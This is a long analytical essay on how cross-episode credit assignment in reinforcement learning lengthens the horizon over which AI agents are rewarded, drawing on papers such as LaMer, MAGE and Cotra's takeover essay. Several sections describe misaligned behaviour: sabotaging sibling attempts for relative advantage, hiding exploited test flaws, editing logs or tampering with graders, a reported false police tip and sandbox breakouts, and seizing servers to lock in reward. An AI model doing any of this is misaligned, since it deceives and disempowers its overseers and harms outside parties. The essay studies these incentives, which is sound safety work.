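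With Mistral Large, the control agent succeeded in 6.4 percent of conversations, the agent that learned only its result in 10.3 percent, and the agent that received corrections in 17.0 percent. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, went from 24.8 percent without a store to 39.7 percent with corrections. The lessons helped mainly when the same task was repeated. Mistral Large with corrections solved 9 tasks on the first trial, close to the control's 6, and 23 on the fourth, while the control's rate stayed flat. Lessons from other tasks made little difference, even though the store held lessons from most of them by the end of the first round.

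The model's weights were not updated during these trials, so the incentivized horizon was zero. The model wrote lessons because it was prompted to, using whatever note-taking skill it had from earlier training. Improvement from one episode to the next is therefore not evidence that training has rewarded an agent for planning ahead.

A memory store can still favor some notes over others. The store that Tablan and colleagues used ranks its entries partly by whether agents reported them useful, and it prunes entries that have decayed. *MemQ* (2026) describes a more formal version that learns a value for each memory and passes credit back from later memories to the earlier ones that helped produce them. This credit can cross many episodes, but it changes only which memories an agent retrieves.

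Notes can also help a model that did not write them. Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9 percent of conversations when it read a frozen copy of the store that Claude Sonnet 5 had built, compared with 17.0 percent when it used its own corrected lessons. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate also rose, from 24.8 to 31.4 percent, when it used Mistral Large's notes. A note can therefore affect other models without any of those effects reaching the weights of the agent that wrote it.

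### Training with a store but without shared credit

Now suppose that the weights do change and the store is present throughout training. Writing a note takes a few steps, which lowers the chance of success in the current episode by 5 percentage points, but the note raises the chance in the next episode by 30 points. If the update credits each episode only with its own reward, the credit for writing the note is −0.05, and training discourages it. As in the cooperation game, training would favour the note only if the cross-episode discount exceeded the loss in the current episode divided by the gain in the next, which here is 1/6.

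Even without credit from later episodes, training reinforces reading notes, because an agent that consults a good note earns more reward in the same episode. Such training can therefore produce a model that uses notes well but has learned nothing about which notes are worth writing. *SkillOS* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) makes a related criticism of earlier research on stored skills, some of which taught agents only to use skills that other models had written.

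A model trained with per-episode credit may still write notes. If writing a note doesn't affect the current episode's reward, the update neither encourages nor discourages it, so the model may keep writing notes as often as before. If writing down a plan helps with the current task, training reinforces the plan for that reason, and any benefit to a later episode is a by-product. Developers can also have a judge score each note as soon as the agent writes it, but this rewards a prediction of the note's usefulness, which doesn't lengthen the incentivized horizon.

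### LaMer: three attempts at the same task

In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) introduced LaMer, a training method that does pass reward back across episodes. LaMer is a form of meta-reinforcement learning, which trains a system on many tasks so that it learns to adapt to new ones. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on several text environments. In Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so it can trap itself. In MineSweeper, it uncovers the safe cells without hitting a mine. In Webshop, it searches a simulated online shop for a product that fits a description.

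Training consists of trials, each with up to three attempts at one task from the same initial state. The trial ends if an attempt succeeds. If an attempt fails, the agent is prompted to reflect in writing on what went wrong and to plan the next attempt. It then starts again with the record of the failed attempt and its reflection in its context.

The return for an action has one part from the current attempt and another from later attempts. For the first action of the first attempt it is

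G₁ = g₁ + 0.6 · g₂ + 0.36 · g₃

where g₁, g₂ and g₃ are the returns that the three attempts earn on their own. The default cross-episode discount is 0.6, and 0.36 is its square. A success pays 10 and a failure 0, but it is simpler to count a success as 1. If the agent fails twice and then succeeds, the actions in the first attempt receive a credit of 0.36 and those in the second 0.6, before any discount for steps within an attempt. The reflections are trained too, on the reward that follows them. A reflection can't improve the attempt it describes, because that attempt is over, so all of its credit comes from later.

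The algorithm therefore treats a trial as one long episode with an extra discount at each restart. Each attempt is nominally an episode, but the incentivized horizon extends to the end of the trial, at most two attempts later. The memory starts empty in the next trial.

Other research also assigns credit across episodes but uses the word "episode" for different units. *METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) trains simulated robots and navigation agents over whole trials, with a memory made of learned numerical summaries instead of text. In *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026), the episodes are phases of a single task, such as gathering facts and checking them. Every phase receives the final reward without a discount, which amounts to ordinary credit assignment within one task.

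### Does LaMer ever reward failing on purpose?

If later success earns credit for earlier actions, an agent might gain by wasting an attempt in order to learn something. LaMer's stopping rule prevents the extreme form of this, where an agent that could succeed immediately waits instead. A trial can contain only one success, which is worth 1 on the first attempt, 0.6 on the second and 0.36 on the third, so waiting would only lower the agent's reward.

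Ending the trial at the first success matters more when the discount is closer to 1. Suppose trials always ran for three attempts, and the agent could either succeed now and learn nothing, or fail now and learn enough to succeed twice later. With a discount of 0.6, the two later successes would be worth 0.96, slightly less than the 1 it would get for succeeding now. With a discount of 0.9, which Jiang and colleagues also tried, they would be worth 1.71. If the trial ends at the first success, the agent can't get the second later reward, so it no longer gains by failing first.

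Training can still favour an approach that is less likely to succeed at first. Suppose a cautious approach succeeds on the first attempt half the time but teaches the agent little, so each later attempt succeeds only 10 percent of the time. A more exploratory approach succeeds on the first attempt 40 percent of the time, and each later attempt succeeds half the time. The expected return is about 0.55 for the cautious approach and 0.63 for the exploratory one. LaMer would therefore reinforce the exploratory approach, while training on the first attempt alone would reinforce the cautious one.

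### What happened to first-attempt success

The table compares LaMer with GiGPO, the strongest ordinary training method in the experiment. GiGPO refines the usual practice of comparing each attempt's score with the scores of other attempts at the same task. The figures are percentages of tasks solved, and success within three attempts includes success on the first or second.

| Environment | First attempt, GiGPO | First attempt, LaMer | Within three, GiGPO | Within three, LaMer |
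|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 42.4 | 44.1 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 44.1 | 55.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | 73.4 | 67.8 | 75.2 | 89.1 |

LaMer solved far more tasks than GiGPO within three attempts in every environment. In MineSweeper and Webshop it solved fewer on the first attempt, as expected if training trades early success for later success. LaMer still scores higher in both on its own measure, which gives earlier successes more weight. With the default discount, it scores 60.4 against GiGPO's 53.8 in MineSweeper and 79.5 against 74.3 in Webshop. It would lose this advantage only if the discount fell below about 0.36 in MineSweeper or 0.33 in Webshop.

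That means the training objective rewards the trade, but it doesn't show that credit from later attempts caused the weaker first attempts. LaMer also trained on a third as many first attempts, which are made without a memory. To give both methods the same amount of data, the researchers sampled 24 independent attempts per task for ordinary training and 8 trials of up to three attempts for LaMer. The effect also depended on the model, so credit from later attempts evidently doesn't have to make early ones worse. With Llama 3.1 8B in place of Qwen3-4B, first-attempt success was higher under LaMer than under GiGPO, at 47.7 percent against 39.1 in MineSweeper and 17.6 against 5.9 in Sokoban.

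Having a memory at test time doesn't alone explain the gains either. When Jiang and colleagues gave the GiGPO agents the same records and reflections during testing, success within three attempts rose to 47.9 percent in Sokoban and 60.4 percent in MineSweeper, but fell to 74.0 percent in Webshop. All three figures are well below LaMer's. But LaMer's agents had both practised with the memory and received credit from later attempts, and this comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

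The best discount varied by environment. Success within three attempts peaked at intermediate values such as 0.6 in Sokoban and Webshop, but was higher at about 0.9 in MineSweeper. An early guess in MineSweeper may reveal information that helps a lot on the next attempt at the same board, which plausibly explains why more credit for later success helps there. Developers who care only about final performance therefore have a reason to lengthen the horizon in some environments but not others.

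The researchers also varied what the memory contained:

| Contents of the memory | Sokoban | MineSweeper | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of past attempts only | 34.8 | 69.5 | 89.3 |
| Reflections only | 56.4 | 80.5 | 92.8 |
| Both | 55.9 | 74.4 | 89.1 |

These are again percentages solved within three attempts. Reflections alone worked best in every case, perhaps because they are shorter and more focused. In Sokoban, agents with only the record did worse than GiGPO's 44.1 percent. So what the agent chose to write mattered, at least in Sokoban and MineSweeper. But even an agent that writes nothing influences the next attempt through the record, because its moves determine what the record shows about the task.

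### MAGE: reward for improvement

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, kept the sequence of three attempts with written reflections but changed the reward. They wanted agents that adapt to an opponent's habits in games such as tic-tac-toe and a small version of poker, and for that purpose only the final result matters. So each attempt earns its improvement over the one before. If the scores are R₁, R₂ and R₃, the rewards are R₁, R₂ − R₁ and R₃ − R₂. (Their "population-based training" means practice against a pool of different opponents. It does not copy successful learners over weaker ones, as the method of the same name did in the cooperation game.)

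Added up without a discount, these rewards telescope:

R₁ + (R₂ − R₁) + (R₃ − R₂) = R₃

The earlier scores cancel, so the first attempt's actions get credit only for the final score. The same is true of the second attempt. Its actions receive R₃ − R₁, but R₁ is already fixed when that attempt begins, so it can't affect which action earns more. An agent trained this way would lose nothing by failing early, and would gain if it learned something from the failure.

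Yang and colleagues state this undiscounted sum as their overall objective. In their experiments, however, they set the cross-episode discount to 0.6, and a discounted sum no longer cancels. Their printed formula for the return also differs from LaMer's. LaMer adds the separate return of each later attempt, while the MAGE formula adds each later attempt's full return, which already includes the attempts after it. The return for the first attempt therefore counts the third attempt's reward twice, once directly and once through the second attempt, which gives that reward a weight of 2 × 0.6² = 0.72.

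The next table shows how much each score contributes to the credit for first-attempt actions, again ignoring the discount for steps within an attempt.

| Rule for first-attempt credit | R₁ | R₂ | R₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMer, discount 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Improvements, plain sum, discount 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Improvements, plain sum, discount 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Improvements, printed formula, discount 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.12 | 0.72 |
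| Improvements, printed formula, discount 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |

With a plain sum and a discount of 0.6, the first attempt's own score would count for slightly more than the final one, which doesn't fit well with the aim of optimizing the final result. The printed formula puts most of the weight on the final score but gives the second score a negative weight. Taken literally, it slightly rewards first-attempt actions for making the second attempt fail. This incentive is probably unimportant in practice, because it is a sixth as strong as the incentive to succeed on the third attempt, and what an agent learns in the first attempt will usually help with both. The second attempt's own actions still earn more when that attempt succeeds. The formula may also be a mistaken way of writing LaMer's simpler sum. Both rules have the same horizon length, but training favours different behaviour under each.

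The results fit an objective that puts little weight on early attempts. In Sokoban, success rose from 40.6 percent on the first attempt to 77.3 percent by the end of the evaluation, and in Webshop from 66.4 to 100 percent. Yang and colleagues warn that their training gives the agent no incentive to maximize reward in the first two attempts, and that it may trail other methods there. The rise alone is weak evidence, because they count a task as solved once any attempt so far has succeeded, so the success rate cannot fall. The comparison with other methods, such as GiGPO, which reached 71.9 percent in Sokoban and 79.7 percent in Webshop, is more informative.

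MAGE also includes a comparison that the LaMer experiments lacked. In one variant, agents trained with the same sequence of attempts and the same reflections, but each attempt received credit only for its own score. These agents still improved between attempts, but they ended with a lower success rate than agents trained with the full MAGE reward. Practice with a memory therefore produces some of the adaptation, and giving an attempt credit for the scores of later attempts produces more.

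The same experiments cast some doubt on how reliable LaMer's advantage is. When Yang and colleagues trained agents with LaMer, the agents reached 70.3 percent in Webshop and 68.8 percent in Sokoban, below GiGPO in both. Jiang and colleagues had found LaMer far ahead of GiGPO in the same two environments, with the same base model, number of attempts and discount. One difference is that the model could reason at length before acting in the MAGE experiments but not in the LaMer experiments. Evidently, the benefits of a longer horizon can disappear when other parts of the training change.

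### Credit for memories that help with other tasks

LaMer and MAGE let an agent retry the same task or face the same opponent. In real use, a lasting memory has to help with tasks the agent hasn't seen yet, and several groups now train models to write such memories.

*Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) rewards an agent for saving skills that it uses just one task later. The agent solves two similar tasks in a row by writing programs, and it can save parts of the first program as skills for the second. The first task's reward rises by 1, with no discount for the delay, if both tasks succeed and the second uses a skill saved in the first. Because both tasks must succeed, the agent can't earn the bonus by neglecting the first to write a better skill. On a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, the trained agent completed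 all three tasks of a scenario 60.7 percent of the time, against 51.8 percent after ordinary training without a skill library. It also needed fewer steps.

Ouyang and colleagues extended the credit over longer sequences and used two models. One, with frozen weights, performs the tasks. The other, the curator, reads the record of each finished task and adds, revises or deletes skills in a shared collection. Each training sequence usually contains ten related tasks and starts with an empty collection. The main part of the curator's reward is the average success on tasks two to ten, so training credits the curator's first edit with the results of nine later tasks, weighted equally. For mathematics problems, sequences contain five to twelve tasks, so the first edit can be credited with the results of up to eleven later tasks.

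On simulated household chores, the acting model succeeded 47.9 percent of the time without a memory, 53.1 percent with an untrained curator and 61.2 percent with a trained one. When the researchers trained the curator on random sequences of tasks instead of related ones, success was 57.3 percent. Earlier edits still received credit for later reward in the random sequences, but they seldom had a chance to affect later tasks. During training, the curator shifted from adding new skills towards revising old ones. Part of the benefit came from a judge that immediately scored the quality of each edit. Without that score, success fell to 58.6 percent.

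Giving every memory edit equal credit is as imprecise as giving equal credit to every command within one task. The edit after the tenth task can't affect any result in the sequence, yet it receives the same credit as the first edit. *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (2026) addresses this by scoring the observable consequences of each edit, such as whether a new fact can still be recovered later and whether the edit stored irrelevant text.

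*EASE* (Xiong and Tan, 2026) keeps the average over later tasks but filters the edits. An edit contributes to the update only if a later task retrieved the edited skill, or would have retrieved it without the edit, and the acting model behaved differently from how it usually does without skills. Compared with equal credit, these tests more closely track how one episode affects another. They do not show that the edit helped, since the reward for the whole sequence still determines whether the update reinforces it.

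*Memory-R2* (Yan, Bahloul and colleagues, 2026) trains over the longest sequences. Its model reads a recorded dialogue session by session and maintains a store of facts, which another model later uses to answer questions. Training starts with dialogues of up to 8 sessions, then moves to 16 and then 32. The score depends on the store's final contents, so a fact written in the first session may have to stay there through 31 more sessions before the model gets credit for writing it.

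Long sequences also make comparisons between runs noisier. Two runs that edit their stores differently in session 2 reach session 20 with different memories, so a better score there may reflect an earlier edit. Yan and colleagues therefore replay some sessions several times from the same saved store, which makes the comparison fair. They score each replay as soon as the session ends, so this cleaner signal covers only one session, and they combine it with the noisier signal from the end of the dialogue.

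Their scoring also shows that credit can go to the wrong session even when the causal link is clear. Each session's edits are scored on questions about facts from that session. If the model deletes a fact from session 3 while it processes session 20, the wrong answers count against session 3. The deletion lowers session 20's score only if one of session 20's own questions needed the fact, and it can even raise that score because the reward penalizes an oversized store.

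*Evolving-RL* (2026) tests each newly written skill on the task it came from and on several related tasks, then uses the average result as the skill's reward. These attempts don't depend on one another, so the method avoids long sequences.

| Training method | What does the writing | Later results credited to the writing | Furthest reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | The acting model | Success on the next task, if it uses the skill | 1 later task |
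| Ouyang and colleagues | A separate curator | Average success on all tasks after the first | 9 later tasks, or up to 11 in mathematics |
| Xiong and Tan | A separate curator | The same average, for edits that pass the filter | The rest of the sequence |
| Yan and colleagues | A model that manages the store | Answers about the session's facts at the end of the dialogue | 31 later sessions |
| *Evolving-RL* | A skill writer | Average success on related tasks | 1 step, to several tasks at once |

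Present and future reward can conflict when the same model both performs tasks and writes the memory, as in LaMer, where learning something for later takes time and adds risk in the current attempt. Rewarding a model for later consequences doesn't create this conflict by itself. The curators in *SkillOS* and *EASE* perform no tasks, so they have no task reward to sacrifice, and the model in *Memory-R2* can't change the recorded dialogues it reads. Suppose developers trained a model that does both jobs on ten different tasks in a row and credited each action with the undiscounted sum of all later rewards. Giving up a guaranteed success on the first task would increase the expected total reward if the resulting note raised the chance of success on each of the other nine by more than about 11 percentage points.

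## What does training reward when the environment is not reset?

A memory store holds only what an agent chose to write down, but an environment that isn't reset also keeps the effects of the agent's other actions, such as a half-edited file, a changed setting or a mug pushed into the corner of a table.

A reset ends this by putting the environment into a starting state that doesn't depend on what the agent did before. *Leave no Trace* (2017) describes the usual practice as drawing each new starting state from a given distribution, so the state can vary between episodes. Shi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *VLRLA*, collected practice data for robot-control models and found it unnecessary to return to one fixed state after each episode. They instead drew varied versions of a task, such as picking up different bottles. The starting-state term of the gradient is zero whether the reset state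 is fixed or varied in this way.

A reset can also be incomplete. Suppose every attempt at a coding task starts with a fresh copy of the project, but all the sandboxes download packages through one cache and run their tests against one database server. A command that corrupts the cache will affect later attempts, even though their project folders look untouched. Agents that share a codebase are even less isolated, because each starts from code the others wrote. On a live website, closing the browser doesn't take back a message that has reached the site's owner.

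### Robots that restore their own workspace

Physical resets take extra equipment and work. *Reset-free Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2024) describes a robot hand that kept dropping balls, so each reset needed a funnel to catch them, a second robot arm to pick them up, and a script to run the procedure. Reset-free reinforcement learning is meant to work with few or no such interventions. In an example from *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a robot learning to close a door has to open it again before it can practise.

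A common solution is to train restoring the environment as a separate skill. *Leave no Trace* trains a second policy to return the robot to the original distribution of starting states. In *Don't Start From Scratch* (2022), a robot alternates between doing a task and undoing it. In one real-world task, each phase lasted 20 steps and an outside reset came only every 400 steps, so about 20 phases ran between resets. Because doing and undoing have different reward functions, training can reward the robot for restoring its workspace even if no reward from the next attempt reaches the restoring actions.

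The return that reset-free learning aims to maximize depends on what the robot is for. Sharma and colleagues distinguish two cases. If the robot will later work in a setting with resets, the goal is the ordinary discounted return from a fresh starting state, and training without resets is only a cheaper way to get there. If the robot learns on the job, the goal is its average reward per step over its whole lifetime:

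C = lim (1/h) · E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_h], as h grows without limit

Under this measure, reward a million steps away counts as much as reward now. A cleaning robot that spent an hour rearranging a cupboard would do well if this saved it a minute on every later day and it worked there long enough.

The two goals, earning reward during training and producing a policy that works from a fresh start, can favour different behaviour. In a simulation of the door task, a standard algorithm with no special provision for resets earned an average reward of 0.37 per step during training, but its final policy never closed the door when tested from a fresh start. Sharma and colleagues explain that this algorithm is rewarded for reaching the goal position and staying there, since a closed door keeps giving reward. A method that alternated between closing and opening the door earned slightly less during training,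 0.33, but its final policy succeeded every time. A third method, which set the robot a graded series of practice goals, earned 0.57 during training and succeeded 94 percent of the time, so opening the door to practise can gain more reward than it loses, even within a single run.

Both goals are ways to judge an algorithm, but its updates may credit actions differently. Sharma and colleagues trained a standard value-based algorithm with different reset intervals, from 1,000 to 200,000 steps, and found that it learned much worse when resets were rare. Such an algorithm estimates the value of each state partly from its estimate for the next one, and without resets these estimates form very long chains. The researchers broke the chains by crediting every thousandth action with only its immediate reward, while the simulation kept running. This solved the problem for a simulated cheetah learning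 to run, but not for a fish learning to reach targets, which has to undo its success before it can practise again.

The cheetah's environment therefore continued past a boundary where the algorithm stopped passing credit back. This boundary shortens the horizon only slightly if the value network doesn't receive the step count as an input, because its estimates then can't depend on how close the boundary is. Its estimate for a given state averages over all visits to similar states, and only about one visit in a thousand falls on a boundary. By this calculation, stopping credit at the boundary has roughly the same effect as multiplying the discount factor by 0.999, which would lower a typical 0.99 to about 0.989. A plain policy gradient that added up rewards only as far as the boundary would instead cut off all credit for later rewards.

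Training without resets is difficult, but it can produce policies that cope better with varied starting states. Sharma and colleagues tested policies for moving a mug from starting states spread evenly over the table. The performance of a policy trained with frequent resets fell by 37 percent, while policies from two reset-free methods lost 2 and 14 percent. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) is a new benchmark for measuring what learners lose without resets.

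### Shared code and separate rewards

Suppose several copies of a language model work on one codebase, each with its own subtask and tests. Developers would probably reward each copy for its own subtask, because a single score for the whole project is a noisy signal about any one copy's actions. If one copy spends some of its turns documenting its code for a second copy that has to build on it, the first copy's chance of success might fall from 80 to 77 percent while the second's rises from 50 to 70 percent. The expected number of successful subtasks rises by 0.17, but the training update for the documentation reflects only the first copy's loss of 0.03, so training discourages writing it.

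When episodes can affect one another but are rewarded separately, training tends to teach a model to focus on its own episode. If episodes are isolated, a model whose goal is reward for every copy of itself has no way to help the other copies, so it can score exactly as well as a model whose goal is reward only for its current actions. If episodes can affect one another, the first model gets chances to help other copies, and it loses reward whenever it does so at its own expense.

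The same reasoning applies when developers ask a model to confess. Suppose a model passes a task by exploiting a flaw in the tests, and developers then ask it, in a second episode with its own reward, to explain honestly what it did. If the model cares about reward in future tasks, it has a motive to hide the flaw, because developers who hear about it will fix it. But the second episode rewards honesty, so the model scores lower there if it conceals the flaw. A model might also tamper with a grader or leave hints for later attempts. Either would take extra steps that the current task doesn't need, and a monitor might catch it.

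As with notes in a memory store, training discourages such help only if it lowers the helper's reward. Likewise, hiding a flaw doesn't lower reward if the grader fails to notice. The penalty also applies only to behavior during training. A model could learn to hold back there while keeping its wider aim, and how likely that is depends on how models acquire motives. If developers scored the project as a whole, the conclusion would reverse, because the reward for writing the documentation would include the full gain of 0.17.

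### A derivation for attempts scored against each other

When a training method scores each attempt against the average of its group, as Golubev and colleagues do, a model that discovers how to sabotage other attempts on a shared machine can gain by doing so. The following derivation isolates that incentive in the smallest group, two attempts at the same task in one live environment. With scores R₁ and R₂, the weight on the first attempt's actions, called its *advantage*, is

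A₁ = R₁ − (R₁ + R₂)/2 = (R₁ − R₂)/2

If both attempts score 1, both advantages are 0 and the update reinforces neither. Now suppose the first attempt does something that makes the second score 0, such as locking a database they both need. The average falls to 0.5, and the advantages become +0.5 and −0.5. Training reinforces everything the first attempt did, including the lock, and discourages everything the second did, however sensible. (Dividing by the standard deviation would turn these numbers into +1 and −1.)

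The first attempt's own score is 1 in both cases. Against a fixed baseline, the lock would earn no extra credit, so the incentive to cause harm comes entirely from comparing the two attempts. This comparison also discourages the first attempt from helping the second, even when helping doesn't lower its own score. If the second attempt was going to fail and the first makes it succeed, the first attempt's advantage drops from +0.5 to 0.

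Repeated updates can make this much worse. Suppose each attempt can sabotage the other without lowering its own score, and the sabotage always works. Sabotaging then raises an attempt's advantage by 0.5 whatever the other attempt does, so training favours sabotage until both attempts always do it. The average reward falls from 1 to 0, and an attempt that then refrained would get an advantage of −0.5, because the other would pass.

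For a group of n attempts, the advantage is

A₁ = ((n − 1)/n) · R₁ − (1/n) · (R₂ + … + Rₙ)

In a group of ten, making one sibling fail is worth a ninth as much as turning one's own failure into a pass. But some actions harm every sibling at once, for instance by overloading a shared test server. Making all the others fail is worth as much as passing oneself, whatever the size of the group.

Comparing attempts within a group also lengthens the incentivized horizon slightly, until the last attempt's score is fixed. If the first attempt ends at noon and the second at one o'clock, a process that the first left running can affect the second's score during that hour, and so change the first attempt's own update. A later attempt's success counts against the earlier action under this comparison, but in its favour under a rule like LaMer's, which passes reward back from one attempt to the next. When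 attempts share state, training can therefore reward an action for harming a later attempt or for helping it, depending on how the later attempt's score enters the update.

### A false tip on a live website

Actions can also have lasting effects that no update takes into account. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's assignment was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", and one of those pages had a police tip form. The instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit using forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

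Anthropic disclosed the case in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with others in which Claude models exploited software flaws or worked around restrictions to reach data. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) also cites a *New York Times* report that Anthropic's agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department, which processed none of them. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. Still, the tip and the applications remained in government systems after the model's runs ended, and Anthropic could not remove them by changing anything in its own test environment.

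Anthropic says the cases occurred during evaluations and internal use, neither of which normally changes a model's weights. Bot Mutiny mentions no reward that depended on what the police did. There may still have been one, but the details make it unlikely. The model left the name and contact fields empty, so the police had nobody to answer. They marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic did not discover it until 28 September. An automatic grader might have checked whether the form was submitted, but that would have rewarded an effect within the episode. Anthropic says the model was apparently just producing example content for its task.

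Training can make harmful lasting effects more likely even when it doesn't reward lasting effects. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses earlier incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. The company suspects that these incidents were partly caused by flawed training environments in which a model could earn reward by cheating. To test this, its researchers trained a model on 80 such environments. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack outside systems to succeed at its task. The same model before that training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. Anthropic does not regard cheating in training as the only cause of such incidents. But the experiment shows that rewarding success at the present task can be enough to make a model willing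 to take actions whose damage, outside a simulation, would outlast the episode.

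## What changes when a grade is given days later?

Anthropic discovered the false police tip ten weeks after its model sent it. If the attempt had been part of training and Anthropic had waited that long to grade it, the grade could have reflected how the police handled the tip. But the reviewer would have had to look beyond the transcript, which would not have changed in that time.

### The date of a grade and the events behind it

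A delayed grade depends on events up to a certain date, which can be earlier than the date someone assigns the grade. Suppose a coding agent finishes a repair on Monday, but because of a backlog, the reviewer doesn't read the transcript until the following Monday. If the repaired program crashes on Wednesday, the crash isn't in the transcript and doesn't affect the grade, so the incentivized horizon ends with the attempt. If the reviewer instead checks on the second Monday whether the program still runs, Wednesday's crash lowers the grade, and the horizon is seven days.

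Events during the week can affect the grade even if the reviewer reads only the transcript. A reviewer who used the program on Wednesday may remember the crash. The agent may have scheduled an email to the reviewer that praises the repair. Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI, describes a more direct way to change the grade in the *Appendices* to a 2022 essay on the blog Cold Takes. A model with access to the computer storing its logs could edit them before review, for instance by correcting its wrong predictions once it knows what happened. Developers can prevent this by sealing the transcript when the attempt ends and giving it to a grader that learns nothing else in the meantime, such as a program with fixed weights.

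| When the grade is fixed | What the grader examines | Latest consequence that can count |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Test results | End of the attempt |
| Day 7 | A sealed transcript and nothing else | End of the attempt |
| Day 7 | A transcript, after a week of using the program | Day 7, through the grader's experience |
| Day 7 | The state of the codebase that day | Day 7 |
| Day 10 | A sealed copy of the codebase from day 7 | Day 7 |
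| At once | A forecast of the codebase on day 7 | End of the attempt |

### Two patches with the same test results

An invented example shows how a later grade can change what training favours. A model can fix a certain kind of bug in two ways. A clean patch changes one function, while an entangled patch makes the same change but also makes a dozen other files depend on it. Both pass the tests 90 percent of the time.

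Over the next week, engineers want to remove 30 percent of the patches of each kind. They remove all of those that are clean but give up on half of those that are entangled, because too much else would break. At the end of the week, 70 percent of the clean patches and 85 percent of the entangled ones remain in the codebase.

If developers grade each patch by its test result, both kinds earn 0.9 on average, and training favors neither. Now suppose they wait a week and give a patch 1 if it is still there and 0 if it is gone. They might choose this grade as a measure of quality because engineers tend to keep good code. If the model chooses each kind half the time, the average grade is 0.775. Entangled patches then get an average weight of +0.075 in the update and clean ones −0.075, so training makes entangled patches more common, even if the model doesn't understand why they last or want them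 to.

The problem comes from both the choice of measure and the longer horizon. If the developers instead check on day seven whether anyone has tried to remove the patch, both kinds of patch score 0.70 and the incentive to entangle disappears, although the horizon is still seven days. However, this measure rewards patches whose faults take more than a week to notice. An immediate test cannot reward entanglement for making a patch last, but it also misses faults that appear during the week.

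### Rewards that developers revise later

Developers don't have to choose between grading now and grading later. They can give a provisional reward, update the model, and correct the reward when they learn more. Let r be the first reward, r′ the revised one, b the baseline and η the size of the training step. The first update and the later correction are

η · (r − b) · ∇ log π and η · (r′ − r) · ∇ log π

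If the weights have hardly changed in between, these add up to η · (r′ − b) · ∇ log π. The provisional reward cancels, and the action gets the same credit as if the developers had waited. In the example, they could give every patch 0.9 at first and replace this with 1 or 0 after a week. The average correction would be −0.05 for entangled patches and −0.20 for clean ones, which restores the difference of 0.15.

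Cotra's main essay, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, describes a hypothetical company that uses human judgments and automated scores to train a model called Alex to do scientific research. Formally, Alex's return includes rewards only up to the end of the current episode. But if the developers later discover that Alex lied or exploited a security flaw to get a high reward, they change that reward to a large negative number.

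In the discussion under the essay, Cotra predicted that developers would revise rewards routinely, not only to punish misconduct. Even for an hour-long episode, they would have reason to base the final reward on information from as long afterwards as possible, because this would teach the model to plan further ahead. Training would not have to slow down, since a provisional reward would always be available. One reader had instead expected that a company in a race would prefer quick training, which would probably make Alex more short-sighted than the people running the company. The reader granted that revised rewards could change this, but doubted that they were the default.

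With the provisional rewards Cotra describes, training doesn't have to wait for a first grade. But the later corrections may not be useful enough to justify collecting them, which depends on how well training can use late information. Her prediction is also about an imagined company, so it offers a plausible motive for revising rewards but no evidence of how often developers do it.

Cotra had argued that revising rewards selects for a model that accepts a low reward now if it expects a high one later. Another reader objected that this assumes the model cares about reward for its own sake. The reader argued that a model that had learned to care about something the rewards usually track, such as not harming people, wouldn't care about edits to its score. Cotra replied that the argument doesn't need that assumption, because each correction moves the model towards behaviour its developers approve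 of after the fact. The model might come to care more about its final reward, or about something that a high final reward helps bring about.

This argument convinced the reader that models would learn to value things over a longer term, but not that they would stop valuing what they had valued before. A model might instead come to value making people happy over the long term. Both points fit the mathematics, because a correction, like any other update, does not favor either of two motives that lead to the same actions.

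Cotra thinks revising rewards later would have some good effects. For example, a model that expects a careful audit would have less to gain from manipulating the person in front of it. But Cotra argues that a model punished after the fact may learn to avoid bad actions only where people could plausibly discover and penalize them later. It would then aim for whatever reward remains on record after all revisions. In the extreme case, it would wait until it could take control of the servers and stop anyone from lowering its reward.

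A recorded reward affects training only if a later update uses it. If a model seized the servers after its last update and gave itself a perfect score, no weights would change. Unless a model has successfully tampered with its rewards during training, no update has reinforced that plan either, so the prediction that a model would try it depends on how the model generalizes from ordinary revisions. A longer incentivized horizon, by contrast, follows directly from the updates. If developers may revise any reward for 90 days and train on the result, that horizon is up to 90 days, even for a task that takes a minute. One commenter argued that revision removes short-sightedness as a safeguard, because even a model that does only short tasks then has a reason to think about the future.

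### Late grades and changed weights

By the time a late grade arrives, the developers may have updated the model many times, so the transcript shows what an older version did. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) separates two measures of this gap. *Policy lag* is the number of updates since the older version, and *policy drift* is how far the model's token probabilities have moved. Neither depends directly on calendar time. Lag can build up within minutes during a training run if some machines generate attempts while others change the weights, but a week without updates adds none.

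The standard correction is to multiply the credit for an attempt by a ratio: the probability that the current model would produce the attempt, divided by the probability that the older model would have done so. For a text of T tokens, this is a product of T smaller ratios, one for each token. Suppose the current model gives every token 0.99 times its old probability. Over 500 tokens the product is

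0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007

so the attempt would count for less than a hundredth of its normal weight. If each ratio were 1.01 instead, the product would be about 145. A change of 1 percent per token, in one direction or the other, can thus give two attempts weights that differ by a factor of about 22,000. An agent that writes 50,000 tokens would reach the figure of 0.007 with a ratio of only 0.9999 per token.

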